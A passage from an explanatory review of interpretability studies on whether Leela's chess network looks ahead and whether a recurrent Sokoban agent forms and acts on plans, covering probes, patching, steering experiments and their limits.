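They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached. In the knight puzzle, a rook head would let the king's square take in information from h4, including any sign that a rook will land there. To test this, they took the heads that match the piece making the third move and set to zero the weights through which squares take in information from that move's target. They kept the weight that leads back to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move itself and would lose only what follows from it. For a rook moving from d4 to h4, this cuts the flow from h4 to every square except d4 in all 29 rook heads, or 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights.

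This experiment used only puzzles whose main line continues after the third move, because there the third move has further consequences for the network to work out. The knight puzzle ends in mate on the third move, so it illustrates the procedure but isn't part of the set. In 60% of the longer puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Cutting the flow from the same square in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect.

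Those two comparisons rule out the most obvious objections, that the damage comes just from disturbing an important square or just from disturbing rook heads. Disturbing the square in the wrong heads does little, as does disturbing the rook heads elsewhere. But the piece-movement heads must also do a lot of simpler work, such as tracking which pieces currently attack which squares, and the experiment can't fully separate that work from look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many heads involved in look-ahead probably don't specialise in one kind of piece.

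### Reading off the third move

The interventions show that certain squares and connections matter, but they don't show directly that the network represents the move "rook to h4". To test for this, the team trained a probe modelled on how L12H12 computes its attention weights. The probe is bilinear, meaning it scores a pair of squares by multiplying their activations together, and it predicts the third move in two steps.

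The first step predicts where the piece will land:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ is the target square of the first move, which the probe takes from the network's output, and t₃ is the target square of the third move. The candidate y ranges over all 64 squares, h is a square's 768 activations after a given layer, and c is a learned constant. U and V are learned tables that each compress 768 numbers to 32. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

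A small version makes this concrete. Suppose that U and V compress to just two numbers, that c is zero, and that V turns the activations of g6 into (1, 2). With three candidate squares, the probe might compute the following:

| Candidate | Activations after U | Score with (1, 2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| h4 | (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | 84% |
| d4 | (1, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 11% |
| a1 | (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 4% |

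The probe would answer h4. The second step has the same form, with its own tables:

P(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax over y of (h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_t₃ + c′)

The second step starts from the square where the piece will land and predicts s₃, the square the piece will come from, which should be d4 in this puzzle. During training this step gets the correct landing square, but during testing it gets the first step's prediction, so a mistake in the first step carries over.

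The team trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 30%. Accuracy mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters. Guessing squares at random would give under 2%, so a probe can work out some answers from scrambled information about the board. The remaining 77 points depend on what the network has learned. Sandmann and colleagues trained the same kind of probe and got 90%.

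Jenner and colleagues describe the 92% as accuracy for the third move, but the plot it comes from covers only the landing square. The two accuracies should be close if the second step rarely fails, since few pieces can usually reach a given square. The filter also makes such a high score possible, because if Black had two good replies, the third move would depend on which one Black chose, and no probe could predict it well. Since Leela had to find every one of the player's moves, the best third move is always the one the network would play, so this probe can't show whether the network represents the best move or its own move.

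Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret, and that he would worry about any claim about the network's mechanism based only on it. The interventions are causal, but it takes some interpretation to say that they concern future moves. He relies on both kinds of evidence together, and on the fact that he could not think of another explanation for such specific effects.

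The researchers would connect the two kinds of evidence if they used the probe to write a chosen third move into the network's activations and the network switched to a first move that prepares it. They have no such result. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction often harms the network's play, but that random changes to the activations do similar harm, so this version of the test is uninformative.

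### Mostly sacrifices

The filter raised the share of puzzles whose first and second moves have the same target square, as in the knight puzzle, from 47% to 83%. The moves usually share a target because the player offers a piece and the opponent takes it. Sacrifices are hard for the small network, so they survived the filter more often. Based on the percentages, the filter kept about 4.4% of the puzzles with a shared target and about 0.8% of the others.

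The team repeated all their experiments separately on puzzles where the first two moves share a target and on the roughly 3,800 where they don't. The effects were generally much stronger in the first group. In the second, most results followed the same pattern but were weaker. The exception was L12H12, where removing the single weight between the third and first targets had less effect than removing the other 4,095, which suggests that the head does something else in those positions. The team also checked whether the head might pass information to the second move's target instead, but cutting that connection had an even smaller effect.

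Cruz sorted the puzzles more finely, by which of the first three moves land on the same square. Patching L12H12 lowered the log odds by 0.73 when the first two moves shared a square and the third went elsewhere. When the first two moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Within the first group, the attention weight between the third and first target squares mattered most when the line ended in checkmate. The knight puzzle shows the mechanism most clearly because it has both a sacrifice, which puts the first two moves on the same square, and a checkmate.

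The main averages therefore describe sacrifices more than tactics in general. For positions where the pieces don't meet on one square, there is still evidence that the third move's target matters, but no good explanation of how the network passes that information along. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices may be "inherently 'more interesting'" for Leela, or that some of the parts they identified specialise in sacrifices.

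### What the team left open

The paper doesn't describe precisely how the network looks ahead. Jenner told Filan that he would ideally have found a clear search tree, but the team had to settle for something broader. At least two procedures would fit the results. The network might start from an attractive later move, such as the mate on h4, and work back to a first move that prepares it. Or it might evaluate each possible first move by its best follow-up. The importance of h4 doesn't rule out pattern recognition, because a network that had memorised this kind of sacrifice as a single pattern would also need information about whether h4 is available. Pattern recognition is a less natural explanation for the heads, which play similar roles across many different positions, although the results for sacrifices show that this regularity has limits.

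The experiments also follow one line at a time. Jenner suspects that the network sometimes compares several, but his evidence is anecdotal. He described an unpublished test on a few hand-made puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack. Disturbing one of the two left the network's evaluation high, while disturbing both made it drop sharply. He never found a way to collect enough such puzzles for a proper experiment.

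The results also don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. The set contains 2.5% of a collection that already consisted of tactical puzzles, and Jenner has since written that the same mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions, though he called this impression anecdotal. Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favour look-ahead more than other domains do. Their main averages have error margins of a few hundredths, but they warn that these cover only statistical error and that unknown systematic errors could be far larger.

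Jenner took on the project partly because of AI safety concerns about systems that plan internally. He later told Filan that its effect on existential risk is "probably not that amazing". Chess is simple enough that it gives unusually clear evidence of look-ahead, and he suspects that planning in a language model would look quite different. He has also written that finding evidence of look-ahead was surprisingly easy, but understanding how the network does it was much harder. Before the project, he had assumed the two would go together.

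His best guess is that look-ahead runs to some extent in every position, even in the puzzles with no measurable effect, since such a mechanism is probably hard for a network to switch off entirely. In many positions, simpler rules of thumb would be enough to find the right move, so the network would play correctly even with the look-ahead removed.

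## How far ahead does Leela's network look, and does this settle its move?

Jenner and colleagues studied the best line only up to its third move, and only in puzzles that Leela's network solves. Later work looked at moves further along the line, searched for signs of a second line, and examined puzzles that the network gets wrong. These failures are especially useful because a network could represent a later move without using it, or use it and still play something else.

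### The fifth and seventh moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz repeated the patching, probing and ablation experiments on longer lines. Counting both players' moves, the fifth and seventh are the network's third and fourth. Cruz describes the range as up to seven moves ahead, but that count includes the present move, so the seventh move is six moves ahead.

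For the fifth move, he reused the original study's 22,500 puzzles. Seven-move puzzles are scarcer, and he found about 2,200 by relaxing the filter in two ways. He let the small comparison network give the correct first move a probability of up to 20%, and he no longer required it to give the opponent's reply a high probability.

Pieces can land on the same squares in many different orders in a long line, so Cruz labelled each puzzle by its sequence of landing squares, numbering each square when a piece first lands there. The knight sacrifice on g6 is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn that captures it land on one square and the rook lands on another. In a 11223 puzzle, the opponent's two moves each capture the piece that has just moved, and the fifth move goes to a new square.

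The size of the effects depended heavily on this pattern. What mattered most was how the last three moves fit together:

| Last three moves | On the board | Five-move example | Effect of patching the last move's square |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAC | the opponent captures the player's piece, and the player then moves elsewhere | 11223 | strong |
| ABC | the three moves land on three different squares | 11234 | moderate |
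| ACC | the player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | 11233 | weak |

Cruz found the same order for the third and fifth moves. For the seventh, the first two patterns had about the same effect. He gives no reason for the weak effect in the last row. Perhaps a recapture is usually an obvious move, which the network can find without much calculation.

The attention head L12H12, which carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's, follows a similar rule. In 11223 puzzles it also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first's and the third's, so it treats moves three, four and five much as it treats moves one, two and three. This counts against the idea that the network has only memorised three-move tactics, since memorisation would not explain why the same pattern recurs two turns later. But the rule does not hold in all puzzles.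 In 12334 puzzles, the head should draw mainly on the fifth move but draws on the third instead, and in 12344 puzzles it seems to do something else entirely.

Other heads are important in other positions. Unlike its neighbour L12H12, L12H17 matters only in longer lines, and more when the line doesn't end in checkmate. The network apparently has several mechanisms, each covering some kinds of tactic.

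The evidence for look-ahead is fairly strong for the fifth move but weak for the seventh. Patching the fifth move's square has a noticeable effect in most of the five-move patterns. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect, and a probe for that square does only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random parameters. The seventh-move results also come from a small set of puzzles, and Cruz places that move near the limit of what the network can do.

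### Two lines at once

Search requires comparing several lines, and Cruz was the first to test systematically whether Leela does this. He looked for puzzles with exactly two serious candidate moves. The network had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and follow-up in each line at least 70%. The best line could not end in mate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

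For the two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move made A's first move more likely, as one would expect. Patching the landing square of B's third move often did the same, so information about a follow-up in one line affects the probability of starting the other.

It is less clear that this shows the network comparing the two lines. Move probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering B's score raises A's probability even if A's own score stays the same. Suppose the network gives A 50%, B 40% and all other moves 10%, and a patch halves only B's weight. The weights are then 50, 20 and 10, so A's probability rises to 50/80, or 62.5%, and its log odds rise by 0.51. Cruz's measurements can't distinguish this effect from a process in which the network weighs one line against the other. The raw scores, before the network converts them to probabilities, would help.

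His other results suggest that the network processes the lines in parallel. Head L12H12 moved information from the third move to the first within each line, and little between lines. In a few puzzles that he built by hand with two different mates, however, the head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other.

Cruz's four groups of puzzles are small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, and he notes that in half to two thirds of the puzzles the network already leaned noticeably towards one of the lines. If search means only scoring more than one first move by its follow-up and playing the one that scores highest, these results are tentative evidence that the network searches. They contain no sign that it considers different replies by the opponent, or drops one line and tries another. Cruz says he can't determine whether the behaviour is true planning or sophisticated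 pattern matching.

### A test on composed problems

The user p.b., who had explained the knight sacrifice as a multi-move pattern in a comment under Jenner's post, later ran an experiment and posted it on the forum LessWrong in September 2024. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* compares the network's two outputs. If the network picks the first move of a mating attack because it has found the mate, its value output should also predict a win, but if it has guessed the move from the look of the position, the value output may not.

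p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the German association for chess composition. Composers invent such positions to be hard to guess, and they look unlike positions from real games, so stored patterns should help less. After removing problems with altered rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish, p.b. kept the 1,895 that had only one winning move. Of these, 1,274 were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

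The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mate problems. Its average estimated probability of winning was about 40% on the mates it solved and about 30% on those it missed, and neither figure changed much with the mate's length. Longer mates were easier for the network, whereas people and search programs find them harder. When the winning side was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to zero, even on problems where the network picked the winning move.

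One of the look-ahead paper's authors replied that the problems were probably too hard. The network would often find the first move by luck, because it looked natural, and its value output would then not be expected to rise. The original study had used its small-network filter to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it would select puzzles that networks of this type are bad at.

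Parts of the test are weaker than they look. p.b. suggests that short mates have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make interesting. If so, the trend with length reflects how surprising the first move is and is weak evidence of look-ahead. A moderate winning probability is also ambiguous. The value output learns from self-play games, so it should roughly equal the average value of the positions that the network's own moves lead to, weighted by the moves' probabilities. If the network gives the only winning move a probability of 45%, rates the position after it as a 90% win, and rates every other move as losing, the consistent value is 0.45 × 0.9, or about 40%. Sandmann and colleagues found that this relation holds fairly well on average for Leela. On the puzzles that were selected by the look-ahead study's filter and that Leela solves, they measured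 a mean winning probability of 63.0%, well above p.b.'s 40%.

The result for material is harder to explain away. If the network ranks a move first but still estimates no chance of winning, it probably hasn't detected the win at all. For those problems, p.b.'s reading seems right.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation does not account for a substantial part of the network's strength, but allowed that it may occasionally contribute. The paper's author found it "quite plausible" that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but objected to ruling out a larger role from such unusual puzzles. Both expected most of the network's parameters to store patterns.

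They do conflict on what the patching and attention results prove. According to p.b., those results fit pattern recognition just as well, and only unfamiliar cases would show the difference. Suppose Black has a bishop on d2 that can block the mate by moving back to h6, and no training game contained such a block. A network that works through the moves would reject the knight sacrifice, while one that relies on the pattern would play it. The paper's author replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two, since a network could generalise from one blocked mate to the same mate on other files, then to mates by other pieces, and so on. On that view, Leela is somewhere in between, with mechanisms that many positions share. As p.b. says, settling the question would require control over the training data, which Cruz's experiments also lacked. Cruz's claim that the network considers several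 lines goes further than p.b.'s conclusion allows, but the small effects he found are compatible with look-ahead that contributes only occasionally.

### What each layer would play

Sandmann and colleagues examined which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped after an earlier layer. Each layer adds something to the numbers on every square and then rescales them. To find the network's choice after layer 9, for example, they set the additions of all later layers to zero, kept the rescaling, and passed the result to the network's ordinary move output. This adapts a technique for language models called the logit lens. It needs no extra training, which matters because a decoder trained to reproduce the final output would tend to hide any disagreement between that output and the middle of the network.

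They then let the policies from all layers play one another:

| Policy read after | Elo |
|---|---|
| the input, before any layer | 351 |
| layer 0 | 609 |
| layer 5 | 993 |
| layer 10 | 1082 |
| layer 11 | 1117 |
| layer 12 | 1356 |
| layer 13 | 1670 |
| layer 14, the full network | 2268 |

Strength barely changes between layers 5 and 11, then rises by more than 1,100 points over the last three layers. The rise begins at layer 12, which contains L12H12. This is consistent with look-ahead but only weak evidence for it, because many other things happen in those layers. The early layers may also hold useful information in a form that the move output can't use, in which case their ratings are too low.

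The network's ranking of moves changes a great deal from layer to layer. In one puzzle, Black wins by giving up a knight on g3 with check and then mating with a rook on h6. The knight move ranks first after layer 6, with 27%. After layer 9 the top move is a queen check that loses the queen, with 49%, and after layer 12 it is the rook move played too early, with 52%. The knight move returns to the top after layer 13 and ends at 88%. Averaged over many positions, the middle layers' ranking of moves is almost unrelated to the final ranking.

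### Forgotten puzzles

In some puzzles, the network ranks the correct first move highest at an earlier layer but not at the final one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. To collect them, they applied the original look-ahead study's filters but selected positions with this pattern. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solves.

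In the puzzles with forgotten moves, the winning line involves a sacrifice 87.3% of the time, and about three quarters of the correct first moves give check. The network instead plays a quiet move, neither a check nor a capture, in 68.3% of cases. Almost half of the winning lines end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two, where looking ahead to the third move should be enough to find the mate.

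In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's reading is still correct after the attention half of the last layer, and only the final step, which processes each square separately, removes the solution. Four other Leela networks, of different sizes and training generations, also have forgotten puzzles, but the team ran its causal experiments on only one network.

### Does the look-ahead still work?

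If look-ahead simply failed in these positions, forgotten puzzles would say little about it. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the original experiments on them. Their results answer different questions, which are easy to run together:

| Question | Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network represent the third move? | a probe names its landing square | correct in up to 79% |
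| Does that information influence the correct move's score? | patching that square does more than 95% of patches to random squares | true in 85.9% |
| Does it put the correct move on top just before the last layer? | cutting the link from the third move's square to the first's in two heads removes the correct move from the top | true in 44.4%, against 7.5% for a control |
| Does it determine the move that the network plays? | the correct move leads the final output | never, since the puzzles were chosen that way |

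The first two results resemble those for solved puzzles. The probe reaches 90% on solved puzzles, but it also does better on solved puzzles than on unsolved ones when the network has random parameters, so part of the gap comes from the positions themselves. In one mate in two, setting the single weight in L12H12 to zero lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the network was using the look-ahead information even though it was about to play a different move. The third move that the probe reads in such a position belongs to a line the network will not enter, so it can't simply be a forecast of the network's own play.

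The third row, which covers the 2,068 puzzles where patching detects look-ahead and the correct move leads after layer 13, needs more caution. The correct move's lead at that layer is often narrow, with a median probability of only 39%, and in the control, unrelated cuts sometimes removed the lead too. Cutting the link in L12H12 alone removed it in 29.9% of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because information can reach the first move's square by other routes.

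Even so, for more than half of these puzzles they haven't shown that look-ahead produced the middle layer's choice. Some middle layers may be right simply because they tend to favour checks and captures, which most of the solutions are. In those cases the final layer would be discarding a lucky guess rather than a solution the network had worked out. The claim that the network computes the solution and then overrides it is well supported for a good part of the forgotten puzzles, but unproven for the rest.

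In a single pass on a forgotten puzzle, neither output rates the position as winning. The value output puts the probability of a win at only 21.6% on average and a loss at 36.3%. After the correct move, the win probability rises to 75.6%. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network plays, but this comparison requires playing both moves and running the network again on each resulting position.

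### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they took concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation code, as McGrath and colleagues had done for AlphaZero, but they did not train probes. For each legal move, they calculated how much it changes a concept such as the safety of the player's own king, and then averaged the changes using a layer's move probabilities as weights:

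Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

Suppose a player has only two moves, a sacrifice that lowers their king safety by 40 points and a quiet move that raises it by 20. A layer that gives the sacrifice 70% and the quiet move 30% scores −28 + 6 = −22. A later layer that gives them 20% and 80% scores −8 + 16 = +8, so it favours safety more.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent and exposing the enemy king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This is a correlation, and the late layers also play much better chess, so some of the shift may just reflect better play.

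To test for a causal effect, the team steered the network by pushing a layer's activations on all 64 squares in the direction that would most change the final policy's preference for a concept. The best setting acted after layer 13 and made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. The team had chosen this setting without using the set of forgotten puzzles, and it recovered 71.7% of those after they removed 53 that appeared in both sets. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

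So the late preference for safety affects the outcome. But steering towards boldness should help on puzzles even if look-ahead had found nothing, since 98.3% of the forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than restore earlier solutions.

The team tried to separate the two effects. Concepts that marked such moves more strongly steered somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.45, but reducing concern for the opponent's threats exceeded the effect predicted from this correlation by more than any other concept. The team also steered the network as early as layer 2 and tracked the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered. About three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the last layer, which suggests that steering mostly weakened the late override rather than helping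 the earlier layers find the move. This is decent evidence that caution displaces correct moves, but the exact share of the 71.7% that comes from restoring a solution the network had already worked out is unknown.

### Would training have asked for the safe move?

The policy network's training targets come from a self-play search, which Sandmann and colleagues ran on every forgotten puzzle. On average the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and it preferred that move in 99.4% of the puzzles. So the network would have learned to play the sacrifice if such positions had come up in training. They probably never did, and the late layers seem to apply a habit that suits ordinary games to positions where it fails.

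In the complete engine, the external search repairs most of these errors. The team ran it with the network's normal policy and with the policy read after layer 13, and counted how often it played the correct first move on forgotten puzzles:

| Positions the search may examine | Normal policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
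| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |

When the engine searches only one position, it plays the move its policy ranks highest. The last layer increases the search needed on these puzzles but improves first moves overall. The policy from layer 13 finds the right move on only 76.7% of the 23,601 solved puzzles. Across both sets, the last layer corrects about 5,500 first moves and spoils about 3,800.

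## Does a Sokoban-playing network hold a plan, and does it act on it?

In its forgotten puzzles, Leela's network held information about a winning line but chose a different move. Sokoban makes it easier to compare what a network represents with what it does. There is no opponent, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, and a level takes dozens of steps, so researchers can read the network's memory early in a level and check it against what the agent did afterwards. The first evidence of planning in Sokoban agents came from their behaviour alone.

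### More time before the first move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the DRC agents in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and proposed judging planning by its effects. An agent that plans should handle unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has more time. They avoided defining planning by an agent's inner workings because that might exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly.

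Their DRC(3,3) agent, with three layers and three ticks per move, did well on all three counts. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new Sokoban levels. A large ResNet, a deep network with no memory between moves, solved 96%, and an agent with a built-in component for simulating the game solved 84%. On levels with seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, the DRC(3,3) agent's success rate fell by only 3.5 percentage points. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on those it had practised. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller DRC agent with one layer and one tick.

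Guez and colleagues tested whether trained agents benefit from extra computing time by making them stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board does not change during these "thinking steps", but the network keeps computing. With these steps, the DRC agents solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, which the team had selected by keeping only levels that a weaker agent failed in ten attempts. An agent whose memory was not arranged like the board showed no such gain.

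A stored table of good responses would not improve with extra steps, so the network's improvement counts against pure memorisation. But any looped calculation that takes a while to settle would also benefit from extra steps, so the improvement can't show that the network is settling on a plan.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for two billion steps and found a similar benefit. Six thinking steps raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7 points, with 6.9% of levels changing from failed to solved and 2.2% from solved to failed. On the levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

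Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it was without touching a box. The loops seem wasteful, because each step subtracts 0.1 points, against a reward of 10 for finishing the level, and training discounts later rewards by 3% per step. The researchers suspected that the agent had learned on its own to get thinking steps this way, and they collected 13,702 of these loops on medium levels to test the idea.

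Most loops began in the first five steps of a level, when a bad push can do the most harm. Forcing the agent to stand still for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early loops. In another test, whenever the agent was about to start a loop, the researchers made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after the loop for 30 steps or more, which is as long as a typical solution. They also retrained the agent with an extra action, standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agent stood still instead of moving in loops, while the total time it spent stalling stayed about the same.

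Together, these rates, measured over many levels, are good evidence that most of the loops exist because the extra computation helps. The team allows that a small fraction may be accidents. The results don't show what the network computes while the agent walks.

### A memory laid out like the board

The design of the DRC agent explains both why extra steps help and where to look for a plan. The network first converts the board into a grid of numbers, which goes to all three layers. Each layer is a ConvLSTM, a recurrent unit that keeps its memory of each square in a list of values, its cell state. At each tick, the layer updates these values using what it finds on that square and its eight neighbours. For one value, the update is

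new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The network recomputes the gates f and i and the candidate at each tick. If the old value is 2, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and the candidate is 1, the new value is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3. The gate f sets how much of the old value the memory keeps, from nearly all when f is close to 1 to almost none when it is close to 0.

The third layer's output feeds back into the first layer at the next tick. Three layers at three ticks each give nine rounds of computation per move, and in each round information can travel one square in any direction. A shortcut that passes on averages and maxima over the whole board lets some information travel faster. After the third tick, a small conventional network takes the last layer's output and produces the move probabilities and a value estimate. Every tick uses the same parameters, so a thinking step runs the same procedure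 three more times.

This layout makes it natural for the memory at a given square to hold facts about that square of the board, but the architecture doesn't force it to. Experiments had to test whether it does, and whether some of those facts concern the future.

### Labels from what the agent did next

Bush and colleagues tested each of their three requirements for planning. They used probes to find out whether the agent forms plans, watched the decoded plans change to see whether it evaluates them, and changed its activations to see whether the plans influence its moves. Their agent had the same architecture as the one Taufeeque and colleagues trained, but only about an eighth as much training.

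They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of facts about single squares, and chose two:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction it will come the next time.
- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square again, and if so, in which direction the next one will go.

Each label is one of the four directions or "never". Suppose a box stands on square P, with Q, R and a target T in a row to its right, and the agent pushes it straight across. At the start, the box push direction is "right" for P, Q and R and "never" for T. The agent will step onto P, Q and R from the left. After the first push, the box is on Q and the box push direction for P changes to "never", unless the agent will later push another box off P.

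The labels come from what the agent went on to do, so they describe this agent in particular. Another agent might take the box to T by a different route, or leave it until last, and its labels would differ. If the agent made a mistake, the labels included the mistake. In the Leela puzzles, by contrast, the network's own third move was always the best one.

### How well can a probe read the plan?

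The team trained the probes on recordings of the agent playing 3,000 levels (about 107,000 positions) and tested them on another 1,000 levels (about 26,000 positions). Each probe takes its input from one layer after the last tick of a move. The smaller version uses the memory of a single square, while the larger uses the 3×3 patch around it and has 1,440 weights, nine times as many.

Most squares never see another push, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time and useless. The team therefore scored each answer separately with F1, which combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds):

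F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For upward pushes, for example, the single-square probe on layer 3 has a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.91, so its F1 is 0.88. The macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the five answers, so the rare directions count as much as "never".

| What the probe reads | Macro F1, box pushes | Macro F1, agent's steps |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the raw board | 0.25 | 0.23 |
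| A 3×3 patch of the raw board | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| One square of memory, layer 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| One square of memory, layer 2 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| One square of memory, layer 3 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| A 3×3 patch of memory, layer 2 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The first row is a weak baseline, because a probe on one square of the raw board has access only to whether that square holds a wall, a box or something else, which is of little use for predicting where a box will go. The second row is a fairer baseline, and the single-square memory probes still perform much better. An untrained network of the same design would be an even stronger baseline, because its memory would already mix information from many squares.

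Widening a probe's view to 3×3 squares doubles its score when it reads the raw board but adds at most about eight points when it reads the network's memory. The information about a square's future is therefore stored mostly at that square. Probes trained to predict only whether a push or a visit will happen, without its direction, do only slightly better, so the memory seems to hold the directions too.

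When the probes' predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes that link particular boxes to particular targets. The routes contain mistakes, more in the agent's own path than in the pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same difference in their agent when they tested similar probes on the most difficult set of levels, where F1 was 86.4% for pushes and 72.3% for the agent's steps. Their probe identified at least 90% of pushes even 50 steps before they happened. A later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), replaces the probes with a simpler reading of individual memory channels.

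### Does the agent evaluate its plans?

This requirement has the weakest evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels in which plans are easy to see and showed the decoded pushes changing tick by tick. In one level, the first plan sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target. With the box in the corridor, the agent could neither get behind it to push it sideways nor reach another box beyond it. Over the following ticks, the decoded plan switches to a longer route that avoids the corridor. In another level, the first plan sends two boxes to the same target, and a later plan redirects one of them. The team also changed levels during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the decoded plan went around it in all five examples shown. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in three of five.

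These are selected examples on hand-made levels, which Bush and colleagues present as qualitative evidence. They don't show how often the agent repairs a bad plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a rare failure of the opposite kind, in which their agent puts a box on a target, takes it off to make room for a second box, and keeps swapping the two indefinitely. The claim that the agent plans by searching forward from boxes and backward from targets, on several routes at once, is also based on examples, as is the claim that plans form on boards with no agent on them.

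Bush and colleagues measured the plan improving over time. They made the agent stand still for five steps in each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. In every layer, later plans matched what the agent then did better, on average, than earlier ones.

A second measurement bears more directly on evaluation. In a set of hand-made levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point at once but seals the corridor and ruins the level. The right move is to push that box aside. The team varied the length of the corridor and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels:

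| Corridor length (squares) | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 |

Each additional four squares required one more step, as one would expect if information about the far end has to travel back to the entrance before it can change the first push. A fixed preference for or against such pushes would not make the number of steps grow with the corridor's length.

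Taufeeque and colleagues found that on hard levels, the plan decoded by their probes was worse at the start of a loop than at comparable moments elsewhere, with an F1 of 51% against 68%. It then improved faster, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a loop. Its F1 was only 31%, against 12.8% for a probe that always predicts yes, and they concluded that the network probably doesn't represent being in a loop. If so, an agent can stall to gain time without representing that it is stalling, though a failed probe is only weak evidence that the representation is absent.

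The two teams differ on whether to call the process a search. Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word for a procedure that produces several candidate plans, estimates the value of each and picks the best. They looked for such values in the memory of individual squares and found no sign that different routes had different scores. They also compared the number of thinking steps a level required with the number of positions that A*, a standard search program, examined to solve it, and found that the two were only weakly related. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't search in their sense. They saw one plan replace another, but didn't see the agent hold two plans at once to compare them. Bush and colleagues require only that plans change in response to their predicted consequences. The corridor measurements support that weaker claim.

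### Steering the agent the long way round

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built two kinds of level, each with a short and a long solution. In the first, the agent can walk to the boxes by two paths, and in the second, it can push one box to its target along two routes. Without interference, the agent takes the short option, so they tried to make it solve the level the long way.

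The intervention reuses the probes' weight vectors. At every step, the team added the vector for "never" to the memory of the squares along the short route. On the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction until the agent had followed it. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. They designed 25 levels of each kind and rotated and reflected them to make eight versions of each level, or 200 levels of each kind. Each figure below is an average over five sets of vectors, with the standard deviation in brackets.

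| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (0.5) | 33.7% (32.7) | 56.2% (1.4) | 31.5% (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (1.9) | 29.8% (36.8) | 72.7% (1.1) | 30.9% (25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (0.0) | 27.8% (37.9) | 80.6% (2.4) | 4.1% (5.4) |

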